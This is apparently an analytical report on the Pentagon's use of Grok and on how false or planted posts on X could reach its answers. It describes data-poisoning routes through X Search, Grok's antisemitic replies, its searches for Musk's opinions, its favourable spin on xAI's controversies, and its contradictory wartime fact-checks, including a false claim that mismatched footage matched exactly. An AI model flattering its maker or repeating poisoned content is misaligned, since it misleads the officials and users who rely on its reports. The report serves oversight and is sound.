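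Others soon repeated the claim in slightly different forms. Futurism attributed it to "multiple officials", although the Journal had cited only people who had reviewed Grok in the government setting. Public Citizen's statement the same day, *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, referred to the model's "susceptibility to manipulation", which could also cover users prompting Grok to break its rules. Both were responding to the Journal article, so neither adds independent evidence.

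### Replies from GSA and the Pentagon

Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing service, defended the agency's procedure. "We rigorously evaluate frontier AI models, including xAI," he told the Journal, and he said GSA would "keep it on schedule" (probably GSA's list of products that agencies can buy). In his statement, he did not dispute the internal report or release any test results.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called xAI one of "America's national champion frontier AI companies" and said the Pentagon was excited to have it on board. In the statement the newspaper printed, he did not respond to the claim about data poisoning.

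Officials argued more specifically that Grok is useful because it plays an adversary well in war games. It may do this well because it seldom refuses requests, the same trait that worried GSA, and so will more readily propose an enemy's ruthless moves. But a war-game player needs to be convincing rather than correct, so success in that role is no evidence that Grok would report reliably on a closed port.

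The Pentagon has also defended using several suppliers. On the day Grok joined GenAI.mil, an official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock", or dependence on one company. Having several assistants helps against contamination only if they rely on different sources.

### Warren's questions about poisoning and testing

In a letter to Hegseth on 15 March, Warren (2026) quoted the Journal's sentence about data poisoning and treated the weakness as an opening for cyberattacks by adversaries. She asked him to respond to ten questions and requests by 30 March. The table shows those most relevant to contamination, with what has become public since.

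| Warren's question or request | Public answer |
|---|---|
| A copy of the agreement to use Grok in classified systems | None; Warren was still asking about its wording in July |
| Safeguards against data poisoning that could compromise Grok's outputs | None |
| Whether the Pentagon required fixes for the GSA and NSA concerns | None |
| Whether critical operational systems would use Grok | A partial answer, in a court filing |
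| Safeguards against Grok contributing to "erroneous targeting decisions" | None |
| Whether Grok had gone through the Pentagon's test and evaluation process | None |

Warren's question about targeting concerns the last step in the critics' sequence, when a commander acts on a wrong answer, but in it she did not specify where the error would come from. She was also worried about information leaving Grok, and pointed out that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had appeared in Google's search results.

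The court filing was a sworn statement to a federal court in Mississippi by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. In it, he said the military relies on versions of xAI's commercial products known as the "Grok Gov Model". Common Dreams reported that the military used such a model to help hit 2,000 targets in Iran with more than 2,000 munitions within 96 hours. The statement makes Warren's question about targeting more pressing, but Grok's use in the strikes is not evidence that posts from X played any part in them.

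The Pentagon may have answered some of Warren's other questions in private, despite the lack of a public reply. When a reporter asked about her September 2025 letter, a spokesperson said that for letters from Congress "the department responds directly to the author", according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*.

However, her next letter on the subject suggests that the Pentagon probably did not answer her fully in private. On 6 July, Warren (2026) complained of the Pentagon's "continued refusal to provide Congress or the public with answers" about its AI contracts. The earlier request she cited was a 23 March letter about Anthropic, so the complaint may not cover all her questions about Grok. But she also asked how the terms xAI accepted in February differed from those in the May agreements. She probably would not have needed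 to ask if the Pentagon had sent her the xAI agreement she requested in March.

In her July letter, Warren asked how the Pentagon validates AI-generated targeting information and what internal tests it runs to compare "the accuracy and soundness" of models from different suppliers. She did not mention data poisoning or X, but the tests she asked about could show whether Grok repeats false reports more often than Gemini or ChatGPT, if they included such reports. She asked for answers by 20 July, and the Pentagon has not published any.

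## How Grok searches X and writes an answer

Grok finds posts through X Search, a tool that xAI offers to programmers who build its commercial models into their own software. xAI documents the tool in enough detail for outsiders to trace how a post on X ends up in an answer. The Pentagon has published nothing comparable about Grok for Government.

In a hypothetical example, a false post on X at 9:00 a.m. says that an explosion has closed the fictional port of Almera. An officer asks Grok about the port at 9:10, and the harbor authority denies the claim at 9:30.

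### Choosing a search

A programmer sends Grok a question and a list of tools it may use. According to xAI's *Tools Overview*, Grok analyzes the question and either calls a tool or writes an answer. It repeats this step with the results of each tool call until it has enough information to answer. X Search and the other built-in tools run on xAI's servers.

Grok may answer without searching, using only its training data, which ends before that morning. It might then describe Almera as open and busy. That would be correct in this case, but Grok could give the same answer after a real explosion. The officer can check whether the answer cites anything published that day.

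If Grok searches X, it can choose from four functions, according to xAI's *X Search*. The port examples in the table are invented.

| Function | What it does | Use in the port example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Matches words, and sorts the posts by "Top" or "Latest" | Finds posts with "Almera" and "explosion" | Misses posts that say "blast" or use the local language |
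| Semantic search | Matches meaning rather than exact words | Finds "loud bang down at the docks" | Returns a safety drill, or a blast at another port |
| User search | Finds accounts by name or description | Finds the harbor authority's account | Finds an impostor with a similar name |
| Thread fetch | Fetches a post with its parent posts and replies | Collects replies to the first report | Brings in jokes, copies and organized support for the rumor |

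Grok writes its own queries and decides how many searches to run, but the officer's wording can influence its searches. If the officer asks "How bad is the explosion at Almera?", a query based on that question will mostly find posts that also assume there was an explosion. A query based on "Is Almera open this morning?" is more likely to also find posts about ships unloading as usual.

The sort order also affects which posts Grok finds. xAI does not explain in its documentation how "Top" ranks posts. If it favors popular ones, as the name suggests, a rumor with thousands of reposts could crowd out a denial posted two minutes earlier. "Latest" would make the denial more likely to appear, but it could also fill the results with new copies of the rumor.

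xAI's software records each search under the name of its function, so a programmer can see which kinds Grok ran. An office worker using a finished chat product may see only the answer.

### Filters for accounts and dates, and the reading of images

A programmer can limit X Search to up to 20 accounts or exclude up to 20, but not both in one request. Limiting it to the harbor authority's account would keep out most rumors, but at ten past nine the authority has not yet posted about the explosion, so Grok would have to interpret the lack of a post. Excluding accounts blocks only those that someone already distrusts, and a forger can get around this by opening a new one.

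According to xAI, the account filters apply to keyword and semantic searches but not to thread fetches. If Grok fetches the harbor authority's latest post with its replies, it can still receive replies from accounts that the programmer excluded.

The date filter works in whole days of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so it cannot separate posts made before the denial from those made after it. If Almera's clocks are eight hours ahead of UTC, a report of normal traffic posted at 7 a.m. is dated the previous day in UTC, and a search for the local date misses it. If a programmer adds a time of day to the date, the tool ignores the date and searches without a limit. Posts about a real explosion years ago could then appear among the morning's results. The officer can catch this by opening each cited post and checking when it was published.

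By default, Grok reads only the text of posts. It would read "Huge explosion at Almera right now" but not the attached photograph, which might show a different port. A programmer can also let Grok read images and video. Grok might then detect a sign in the wrong language, or it might treat the photograph as confirmation. If a request includes both X Search and xAI's separate tool for searching the web, turning on image reading for the web also turns it on for X, according to xAI's *Web Search*. The officer can use an ordinary image search to look for earlier copies of the photograph.

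### Writing the answer and citing posts

Once Grok has the posts, it has to work out how many independent reports they contain. Ten posts about an explosion may come from ten people who heard it or from ten people who read the same post. xAI's documentation doesn't describe a step that groups copies of a claim or rates accounts for reliability, so the count seems to depend on the model's judgment.

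xAI's *Citations* describes two kinds of citation that can come with Grok's answer. One is a list of every source Grok came across, including any it looked at but didn't use. The other is a set of links in the text where Grok refers to a source. These links are more useful for checking a particular claim, but Grok controls their placement and may leave them out. In one of xAI's programming kits, they are off unless the programmer asks for them.

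Suppose Grok answers that, according to reports on X, an explosion has closed Almera, and adds three links. The links show that three people posted this, but they don't prove there was an explosion. The officer can open them to see whether all three posts go back to one account and whether anyone who posted was at the port. At ten past nine there is no denial to find yet, so phoning the harbor would be a better check than reading more on X. Asking Grok again half an hour later would also take little effort and might bring up the denial.

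### A few dozen posts out of 350 million

xAI's documentation contains two sample counts of the posts that Grok fetched. One request, limited to SpaceX's own account and a single month, fetched 19 posts. Another fetched 44 posts and three user profiles in two searches. Even 44 may be too high as a count of different posts, because xAI counts a post twice if two searches return it.

X receives 350 million posts a day, according to SpaceX's share prospectus, so 44 posts are about one in every eight million of a day's posts. At the average rate, people and programs would add about 2.4 million posts in the ten minutes between the rumor about Almera and the officer's question.

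Cost is one reason for small samples. xAI charges $5 per thousand posts and $10 per thousand profiles, so the larger sample would cost 25 cents, plus a charge for the text the model processes. Fetching a whole day's posts from X at that price would cost $1.75 million. xAI advises customers who want to spend less to narrow the accounts and dates and to allow fewer rounds of searching, which leaves Grok with fewer posts to compare.

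Comparing the 44 posts with the day's 350 million makes the sample look worse than it is, because Grok does not pick posts at random and hardly any of the day's posts concern Almera. If 2,000 do, the 44 are about 2% of them. One post from the harbor authority could also be more useful than all the rest.

But the same selection also helps forgers. Someone who wants Grok to repeat a false report about a minor port only has to supply a good share of the few dozen posts that a search for that port returns. This should be easiest for places that few people post about, and in the first minutes of a story.

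### Whose posts Grok can find

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines "daily posts" to include replies, reposts, quotes and Grok's interactions with users, so many of the 350 million daily posts are not new reports by people. The total may also include AI-generated posts and AI-managed accounts. In 2023, X said that only 100 million of its 500 million daily posts were original, according to Social Media Today. If that proportion still held in 2026, about 70 million of the 350 million would be original. Because Grok answers users publicly on X, a search could return one of its own earlier replies about Almera as though it were another report.

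The prospectus does not show how many accounts are bots. SpaceX counted about 1.3 billion accounts active on X or Grok over twelve months and warned that the figure may include fake, spam and bot accounts. The figure of 550 million monthly users also covers both services, so X alone may have fewer. The difference between the two figures is not an estimate of bots, because many people log in only occasionally.

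X Search may favor posts from paying users. X had about 4.4 million Premium subscribers, fewer than 1% of its users, and has advertised higher placement of replies as a benefit of subscribing. xAI does not state whether subscribing also affects X Search results. If it does, a small group of users has an advantage, and anyone who wants to spread forgeries can buy the same advantage by subscribing.

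Most people don't use X at all. Even 550 million users are only about 7% of the world's population. China, Russia and Iran block X, so dockworkers there need special software to post. In many other countries, people share local news mainly on WhatsApp or Telegram. If Almera were in such a place, a lack of posts about an explosion would be weak evidence that nothing had happened.

SpaceX argues that X improves Grok by "grounding outputs in up-to-date knowledge and diverse viewpoints". The claim about up-to-date knowledge is convincing, because a post can appear well before a news report. Diverse viewpoints are useful on a disputed policy, but they do little to establish whether a port is open, which depends on hearing from someone there.

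### Three possible arrangements at Impact Level 5

The Pentagon has not published how data from X would reach Grok for Government at IL5. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a defense official as saying that CUI "cannot be on a commercial model" and reports that, according to the official, the Pentagon has to build a separate environment for it. According to a former official, DISA builds the environment while the NSA looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out. The article is about ChatGPT, but Grok for Government handles the same kind of information, so similar rules probably apply.

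The commercial X Search runs on xAI's servers, so using it from a separate environment would require an outside connection. The Pentagon could allow live queries to X, import a copy of posts, or give Grok no access to X. Such choices are common in the industry. For example, programmers can set search to live, cached or disabled in OpenAI's *web search* tool. The Pentagon's choice for Grok is unknown.

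With live queries, Grok would write a search inside the secure environment, send it to X and receive the posts. It could find the rumor about Almera at 9:10 and the denial shortly after 9:30. Only this arrangement fully fits the promise of "real-time" insights, but it is also the fastest way for a planted post to reach an officer.

A live query could also reveal what the Pentagon is interested in. If the officer uploads a shipping schedule and asks whether the route is safe, Grok might put the name of the port, the berth and the cargo into its query. Those details would then leave the secure environment even though the schedule did not. A search for "Almera explosion" reveals less, but if several Pentagon users search for the same minor port in one week, anyone who can read the logs may guess that ships are going there. That would include staff of the company that owns X, if it kept such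 logs and could tell where the queries came from, and any spy who broke into the logs.

Microsoft warns customers in its *web search* documentation that their data leaves their "compliance and geo boundary" when a model searches with Bing. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by removing details from queries and hiding which office sent them, but a query about a port would still have to name it.

An imported copy would avoid this, because Grok would search posts already inside the secure environment. X lets programmers search the past seven days of posts, with up to 100 posts per request, and also search its full archive. At 100 posts per request, copying a full day's posts would take 3.5 million requests. Somebody would probably choose subjects and accounts in advance, so posts about a port that nobody had thought of would be missing.

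Grok's answer would also depend on when the copy was made. A copy made at nine would probably not include the rumor, while one made at a quarter past nine would include the rumor but not the denial. Grok might then keep repeating the story until the next update, even after the author had deleted the post. But staff could use the delay to remove known forgeries before anyone searched the copy.

Without access to X, Grok would have no information about the morning's events unless it had another source. Removing X Search stops Grok from finding rumors on X, but users can still paste them into the chat. If the officer pasted in the false post and asked what it meant for the supply route, Grok might treat the explosion as fact, and it would have no other posts to compare the claim with.

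### Gemini and ChatGPT Mil

The other two assistants on GenAI.mil show what the Pentagon has accepted at IL5 so far. The table separates what sources have reported about the military versions from what the companies document only for commercial customers.

| Assistant | Reported for GenAI.mil | Documented only for the commercial product |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | A promise of X data in December 2025, but no search arrangement | Live search of posts through xAI's servers |
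| Gemini | Grounding in Google Search | Storage of search queries for up to three days, or a version that stores no customer data |
| ChatGPT | An "Offline Search capability" with citations | Search of saved web pages, not in real time |

Grounding means a model bases its answer on material it has looked up. Gemini does this with Google Search, so the Pentagon appears willing to let an assistant at IL5 draw on the public internet. An official told Nextgov that Gemini was the assistant to use for searching and for collecting material from particular sources, which suggests the feature works in practice.

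The Pentagon has not explained what happens to Gemini's queries. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, the ordinary commercial version stores queries based on users' prompts for up to three days, and customers cannot turn this off. The stored queries are not linked to a customer. For customers under stricter rules, Google Cloud offers *Web Grounding for Enterprise*, which does not store customer data. The Pentagon may use that product or have its own terms. If it found a safe way to send queries to Google, it could perhaps do the same with X.

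ChatGPT Mil seems closer to the imported copy. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a commercial feature with nearly the same name, which is available to some federal customers. It searches pages that OpenAI has saved. The document does not mention ChatGPT Mil, so the match is an inference. If the inference is right, ChatGPT Mil would probably have no information about Almera at ten past nine. New pages and pages that require a login are often missing, which would rule out much of X. OpenAI also warns that results may not show when it saved a page, and that saved pages can contain errors or malicious instructions.

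The Pentagon did not mention X data when it launched Grok. The Department of War release on ChatGPT Mil, from the same day, lists chat, files, projects and custom versions of the assistant, but not the search feature that DefenseScoop's source described. If the Pentagon left a working search feature out of that release, it could also have left X Search out of the Grok release, so the omission is weaker evidence that Grok lacks X Search.

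For the officer with a question about Almera, Gemini is probably the most useful second opinion on the site, because it can find the harbor authority's website and local newspapers through Google. Those sources are independent of X only if their writers did their own reporting. If a newspaper copied the nine o'clock post, Gemini would find the same false story in a more respectable source.

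## July 2025: Grok repeats users' posts and looks up Musk's opinions

In July 2025, posts on X shaped the public Grok's answers in two ways. On 8 July, Grok's account on X published antisemitic replies that followed the tone of users' posts. Later that week, users of the new Grok 4 model saw it look up Elon Musk's posts before giving an opinion. Both incidents are relevant to the critics' second claim, that Grok passes on what it finds on X, but neither involved a false report about a military matter.

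### The antisemitic replies of 8 July

X users can tag "@grok" in a post, and the bot replies publicly. On 8 July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some replies contained Nazi references that no user had asked for, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The Daily Dot reported that the account that set off the episode, which used the name Cindy Steinberg, was probably fake. xAI switched the bot off that afternoon. The company said it was removing the posts and had acted to stop Grok from posting hate speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

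Three days later xAI published an explanation, which the website *Groks instructies* has copied in full. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update had added outdated instructions to the bot's prompt. They stayed active for 16 hours, until the shutdown at about 3:13 p.m. the next day. xAI said the fault was independent of the language model and affected no other service that used Grok.

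To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what changed. It blamed three instructions to the bot: not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the "tone, context and language of the post", and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI did not include the results in its statement.

One user might post an insult about an ethnic group, and a second might tag Grok underneath to ask whether it agrees. Grok receives the thread along with its instructions, and the instruction to match the post's tone makes an insulting reply more likely. If a third user then asks for more, Grok presumably reads that reply as part of the thread. xAI said this reinforced "any previously user-triggered leanings", including hate speech in the same thread. This did not require X Search, because users had tagged Grok in the threads.

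Two other lines in the outdated instructions would matter more to an analyst, although xAI did not blame them. One barred links and citations, so a reader of a false report would have had no source to check. The other was an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", which could have led the bot to discount an official denial.

xAI's account is the most detailed one available, but it may be incomplete. The Daily Dot reported that users had found strange replies dating back to 5 July, two days before the update. FedScoop reported that someone had apparently added a different instruction before the incident, telling Grok to "not shy away" from certain claims.

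On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which fits xAI's account. Three days later he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). That puts at least some of the blame on training, whereas xAI had said the model was not at fault. Both explanations could be partly right, since an instruction to match extremist posts may bring out material the model has already learned.

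xAI deleted the added instructions and tested the bot again on simulations of the threads that had triggered the replies. It also introduced more monitoring and new checks before release, and said it would publish the bot's new system prompt.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinion

Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, according to PolitiFact. Its answers in the chat product included a visible list of reasoning steps and searches, unlike the bot's short public replies.

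Two days after the release, Willison (*Grok*, 2025), an independent AI researcher, described a test on his own paid account. He asked Grok which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and requested a one-word answer. Grok first searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel". One of its visible comments was that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence".

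The list of searches is firmer evidence than Grok's comments about its reasoning, because it shows what the software looked up, while a model's description of its own reasoning can leave out what decided the answer. In this case the comments were at least consistent with the searches. In another user's test, one comment read "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered", according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*.

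Others soon reported similar results. Willison had heard of the behavior from Jeremy Howard, a data scientist. The Verge's *Grok searches for Elon Musk’s opinion before answering tough questions* describes Howard's recording. eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports a test by the news agency AFP, and The Decoder collected further examples. The table includes the results that did not fit the pattern.

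| Tester | Question | What Grok 4 did |
|---|---|---|
| Willison | Which side it supports, in one word | Searched for Musk's views and answered "Israel" |
| Howard | Its opinion on Israel and Palestine | Gave 64 citations, 54 of them about Musk |
| TechCrunch | US immigration policy | Searched for Musk's views |
| AFP | Whether "we" should colonize Mars | Looked up Musk's latest posts and gave his opinion as the main response |
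| A user on X | The same question as Willison's | Searched for Grok's own past statements and answered "Palestine" |
| Willison | Which side "one" should support | Ran three web searches and two X searches, then wrote a long comparison |
| Not named | The best type of mango | Made no reference to Musk |

These tests show that the behavior was easy to reproduce, but not how often it occurred. People are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, and the same question can produce different searches on different days. The wording clearly mattered, since replacing "you" with "one" led to a broader search, but the behavior also appeared when AFP asked a question that did not ask for Grok's own opinion.

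Grok 4's system prompt, which the model repeated on request, did not mention Musk. It told the model to look for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions. Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, and so treated Musk's views as a guide to its own. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that when users asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company".

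xAI corrected this by adding a line to the prompt. Answers had to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

In the same statement, xAI described another fault, which involved fewer people but is closer to the critics' warning. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the viral "MechaHitler" joke and answered with it. Material from one Grok incident had reached a newer model through search within days.

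Willison (2025) reported that xAI corrected this by instructing Grok that outside sources about its identity "cannot be trusted" and that it should avoid searching for them. A later copy of the prompt, printed in *Don't Change My View* (2025), also includes an instruction to reject Grok's earlier vulgar replies if they appear in search results. Such rules work when xAI already has the answer. They would not help with the rumor about the port of Almera, because Grok has to rely on other people's accounts to report the morning's news.

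### The May 2025 replies and three separate causes

Two months earlier, Grok had inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, into replies to unrelated questions. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy*, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. If that account is right, the replies did not depend on any post that Grok had retrieved, and even a perfect filter for false content on X would not have prevented them.

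xAI did not disclose who had made the change, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* noted. It promised to publish its prompts, so that the public could review each change, according to IT-Online. It also promised constant monitoring and stricter checks on its staff's changes. Less than eight weeks later, the July update still added the outdated instructions to the live bot.

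The May and July cases had three causes that call for different remedies: hostile users, the operator's instructions and the owner's prominence. Hostile users contributed heavily to the replies of 8 July, but people try to provoke chatbots every day. By xAI's account, they succeeded so widely that day because the bot had been instructed to match their tone. Blocking the worst accounts would have helped a little, but much less than deleting three lines of the instructions did.

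The operator's instructions can also slant answers without any hostile user. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) describes how The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, xAI's updates had shifted its answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third. xAI could evidently change Grok's answers for all users at once, though not always in the direction Musk wanted.

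Grok searched for Musk's views because of his prominence, even though its published instructions did not mention him and nobody had planted anything. The posts were genuine and came from his account, so a check for bots or forgeries would have passed them. The fault was that Grok gave too much weight to one man's opinion. This may not matter for a question about the status of a port, since Musk is unlikely to have posted about it, but it could matter for one about a war or a weapons program that he has posted about often.

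### Evidence from 2026

In August 2026, less than three weeks before Grok reached GenAI.mil, hostile users could still manipulate the public bot. They got it to repeat abusive text from their own profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026).

The evidence on Musk's influence is less direct. An undated later copy of Grok's prompt, posted online by elifuzz, still bans searching for his beliefs, so xAI seems to have kept the correction. But the ban covers only requests for a "personal opinion" on contentious topics that do not require a search. Read literally, it does not stop Grok from consulting Musk's posts to answer questions about current events.

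Grok's answers do not simply reflect Musk's politics. *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026) reported that in June 2026 The Washington Post found varying degrees of left-leaning bias in several chatbots, including Grok. Posts on X can also shift Grok's answers in ways that have little to do with Musk. Miyazaki and Hall asked five AI models which party fictional voters should choose in a Japanese election, and tested Grok 4.1 Fast both with web search alone and with X search added. According to Stanford APARC, adding X search made Grok recommend left-leaning parties more often, the opposite of what American politics on X would suggest. Nobody had planted posts for the experiment, so ordinary content on X was enough to change the advice.

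In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models favor the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts, and had other AI models grade how favorable the answers were. They then adjusted statistically for some models being more favorable to every company and some stories being worse than others. This produced a "partiality" score between −1 and 1, where 1 would mean entirely favorable answers about a model's own company and entirely unfavorable ones about the rest.

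xAI's models scored 0.148, the highest of the seven companies and about four times OpenAI's 0.036. Google's score of −0.011 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of the three suppliers on GenAI.mil, xAI therefore had the model family most inclined to play down its maker's controversies.

One of the stories was a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts on Israel and Gaza. When asked how a reader should respond to it, Grok 4.3 answered "No changes needed" and called the behavior a "transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had detected and fixed. Finke and Casper picked this example because the answer was unusually favorable to xAI, and they found xAI's newest model less partial than its older ones. They also gave Grok the article along with the question. Their experiment measured how Grok discusses xAI and cannot show whether Grok still looks up Musk's posts.

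### How far this applies to Grok for Government

Grok for Government presumably has its own instructions, which outsiders cannot read. The description of xAI's published prompts mentions the chat assistant and the "@grok" bot but not a government version. So as far as outsiders can tell, the public review that xAI promised after May 2025 does not cover the product that military staff use.

If xAI's explanation of the 8 July replies is right, Grok for Government is unlikely to repeat the fault in the same form. Strangers cannot tag it in a public thread, and the faulty instructions were for a bot designed to be entertaining on X. Posts could still reach Grok for Government in other ways, but they would affect the tone of its answers much less without instructions to imitate them.

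For the same reason, it is less reassuring that the General Services Administration tried to reproduce the July failures before it cleared Grok 4. If the failures came from instructions that only the bot had, testers who used the models without those instructions might have found nothing wrong. Their approval would then be sound for the configuration they tested but weak evidence about any other. The Pentagon would likewise need to repeat its tests whenever SpaceX changes the instructions or the model.

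The searches for Musk's views are more likely to carry over to a government version. Willison and xAI both attribute them to the model's reasoning about who had built it, and xAI suppressed them with a line in the public prompt. A government version without an equivalent line could search for Musk's views as Grok 4 did in its first week, unless later training has removed the behavior. Without access to X or the web, it could not look up his views, but it may have learned the better-known ones in training.

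A related problem could arise in market research, which the Pentagon gives as an example of a use for Grok. SpaceX sells rocket launches and satellite services to the military, and a buyer might ask Grok to compare it with a competitor. Grok might slant the comparison in SpaceX's favor, but this is only a possibility, because Finke and Casper tested news stories rather than purchasing advice. Pentagon staff could check for a slant by asking Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT for the same comparison, then repeating the request with the companies' names removed.

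## Grok's answers about false reports in wartime

During recent wars, people on X have asked Grok whether videos of burning airports and bombed schools are real. Their questions resemble the officer's question about Almera. Grok's answers are public, so researchers can check them against the facts.

Most of this evidence concerns the "@grok" reply account rather than the Grok assistant, which people use in a private chat. Programmers can also send questions to the assistant's models from their own software through xAI's API. Grok for Government is closer to the assistant than to the reply account.

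### The Israel–Iran war of June 2025

*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, draws on about 450,000 posts that Grok's reply account published in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June 2025. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to identify posts about the conflict, including indirect references such as mentions of Hezbollah. Nearly 130,000 posts fit, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification. DFRLab did not name the Grok model, but Grok 3 was current at the time, so the results are out of date.

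The researchers looked closely at Grok's answers about several viral posts but did not check all 130,000 posts for accuracy. The study's best-known figure comes from one viral post, an AI-generated video said to show a ruined airport in Tel Aviv, which had more than 6.8 million views. The uploader tagged Grok and insisted that the video was real, but Grok contradicted him. Other users kept asking about the video, and Grok replied 312 times.

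At first, Grok accepted in 31% of its replies that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. It sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. It also claimed to read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, although the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

Grok's answers improved after a Community Note appeared under the video, because Grok could then retrieve a correction from X. Volunteers on X write and rate these short corrections to misleading posts. The note was visible by 2:39 p.m. Eastern time, and Grok began citing it a minute later. DFRLab did not report how long the video had been online by then. Grok used the note 67 times to call the video inauthentic, though it still told some users that the footage looked real.

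A second AI-generated video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok told several users that it appeared to be real and cited reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports were accurate, but they were about the Iranian attacks in general, not this video. The same mistake could affect the officer at Almera. If nearby ships really had come under attack that week, Grok might treat news of those attacks as confirmation of the false report of an explosion.

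Grok also gave contradictory answers about an account called Daily Iran Military, telling one user that it was the official account of Iran's military and another that it was not. An analyst who got the first answer could mistake a commentator's post for an Iranian government statement.

Grok did better with a written rumor that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 answers, it consistently said it could not verify the claim.

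A month earlier, during fighting between India and Pakistan, Grok had already misidentified an old video of Khartoum airport as a missile strike on a Pakistani air base, according to Arab News' *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict* (2025).

### Maduro's capture and the questions of early 2026

On 3 January 2026 President Trump announced that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The capture was real, but some of the photographs that spread with the news were fake. The European Broadcasting Union's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that a watermark detector showed Google's AI tools had produced several pictures of Maduro under armed guard. That check did not test Grok, and a large sample of questions on all subjects provides better evidence about Grok from those weeks.

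Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, drew a 10% random sample of replies in which users tagged @grok and asked "is this true" or something similar. The sample contained 47,899 questions from January and February 2026. War and geopolitics was the largest named topic, with 4,530 posts. Wack and Warren did not count Venezuela separately or name the model.

Wack and Warren had no independent record of which posts were true, so they checked Grok's verdicts by submitting about 600 of the cases to Perplexity, a rival AI search service. Where Perplexity reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Both systems could still be wrong when they agree, since they may have relied on the same mistaken article. The check also covered all subjects, and Grok may be less accurate on posts about war.

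In the sample, Grok's median reply came after 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the posts in the main analysis ever displayed a Community Note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. If the false post about Almera got a note at that pace, the officer who asked at 9:10 a.m. would see it at about 4:30 p.m.

Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link that users could check. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

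Professional fact-checkers are a better standard than Perplexity. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault and colleagues studied requests from February to September 2025 and hired three fact-checkers to rate a set of posts. In the newest version of their results, which Wack and Warren cite, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time on 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

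Grok 3 therefore agreed with professional fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with each other. This is a good result, although it does not mean that Grok was right 57.9% of the time. When experts disagree this often, many of the posts must be hard to classify as true or false. An earlier version of the study found that Grok models reached through the API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the reply account did, so tests of the account may underestimate Grok.

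Indicator, a news site that tracks these requests, says Grok's assessments may be "more right than wrong at scale", but strongly advises against trusting a single answer about fast-moving news or images of conflict.

### The Iran war of 2026

US and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire took effect on 8 April. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that mentions of Grok on X rose to 1.8 million on the first day, from a daily average of 1.27 million. On 5 March, Musk encouraged users to check any post with Grok. The cases that journalists and fact-checkers then documented come from Grok's reply account on X, and their reports do not name the model it used.

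The most serious case concerned a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, where a strike on the first day of the war killed at least 160 people, most of them children. RTÉ reported that later investigations suggest US forces fired the missiles. Videos of the aftermath were authentic, but some X users claimed they were old footage and that the strike had never happened.

*Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) reports that Grok gave three incompatible answers about one of the videos within about a day. Grok told some users that the video showed a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, after an attack in 2014, others that it showed Kabul in 2021, and others that it showed Minab, which was correct. When a user asked for proof of the Peshawar claim, Grok linked to a 2014 NBC report whose footage looked nothing like the video. When another user pointed this out, Grok replied that the details "all match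 exactly". A journalist had matched the building to a site in Minab on the day of the strike.

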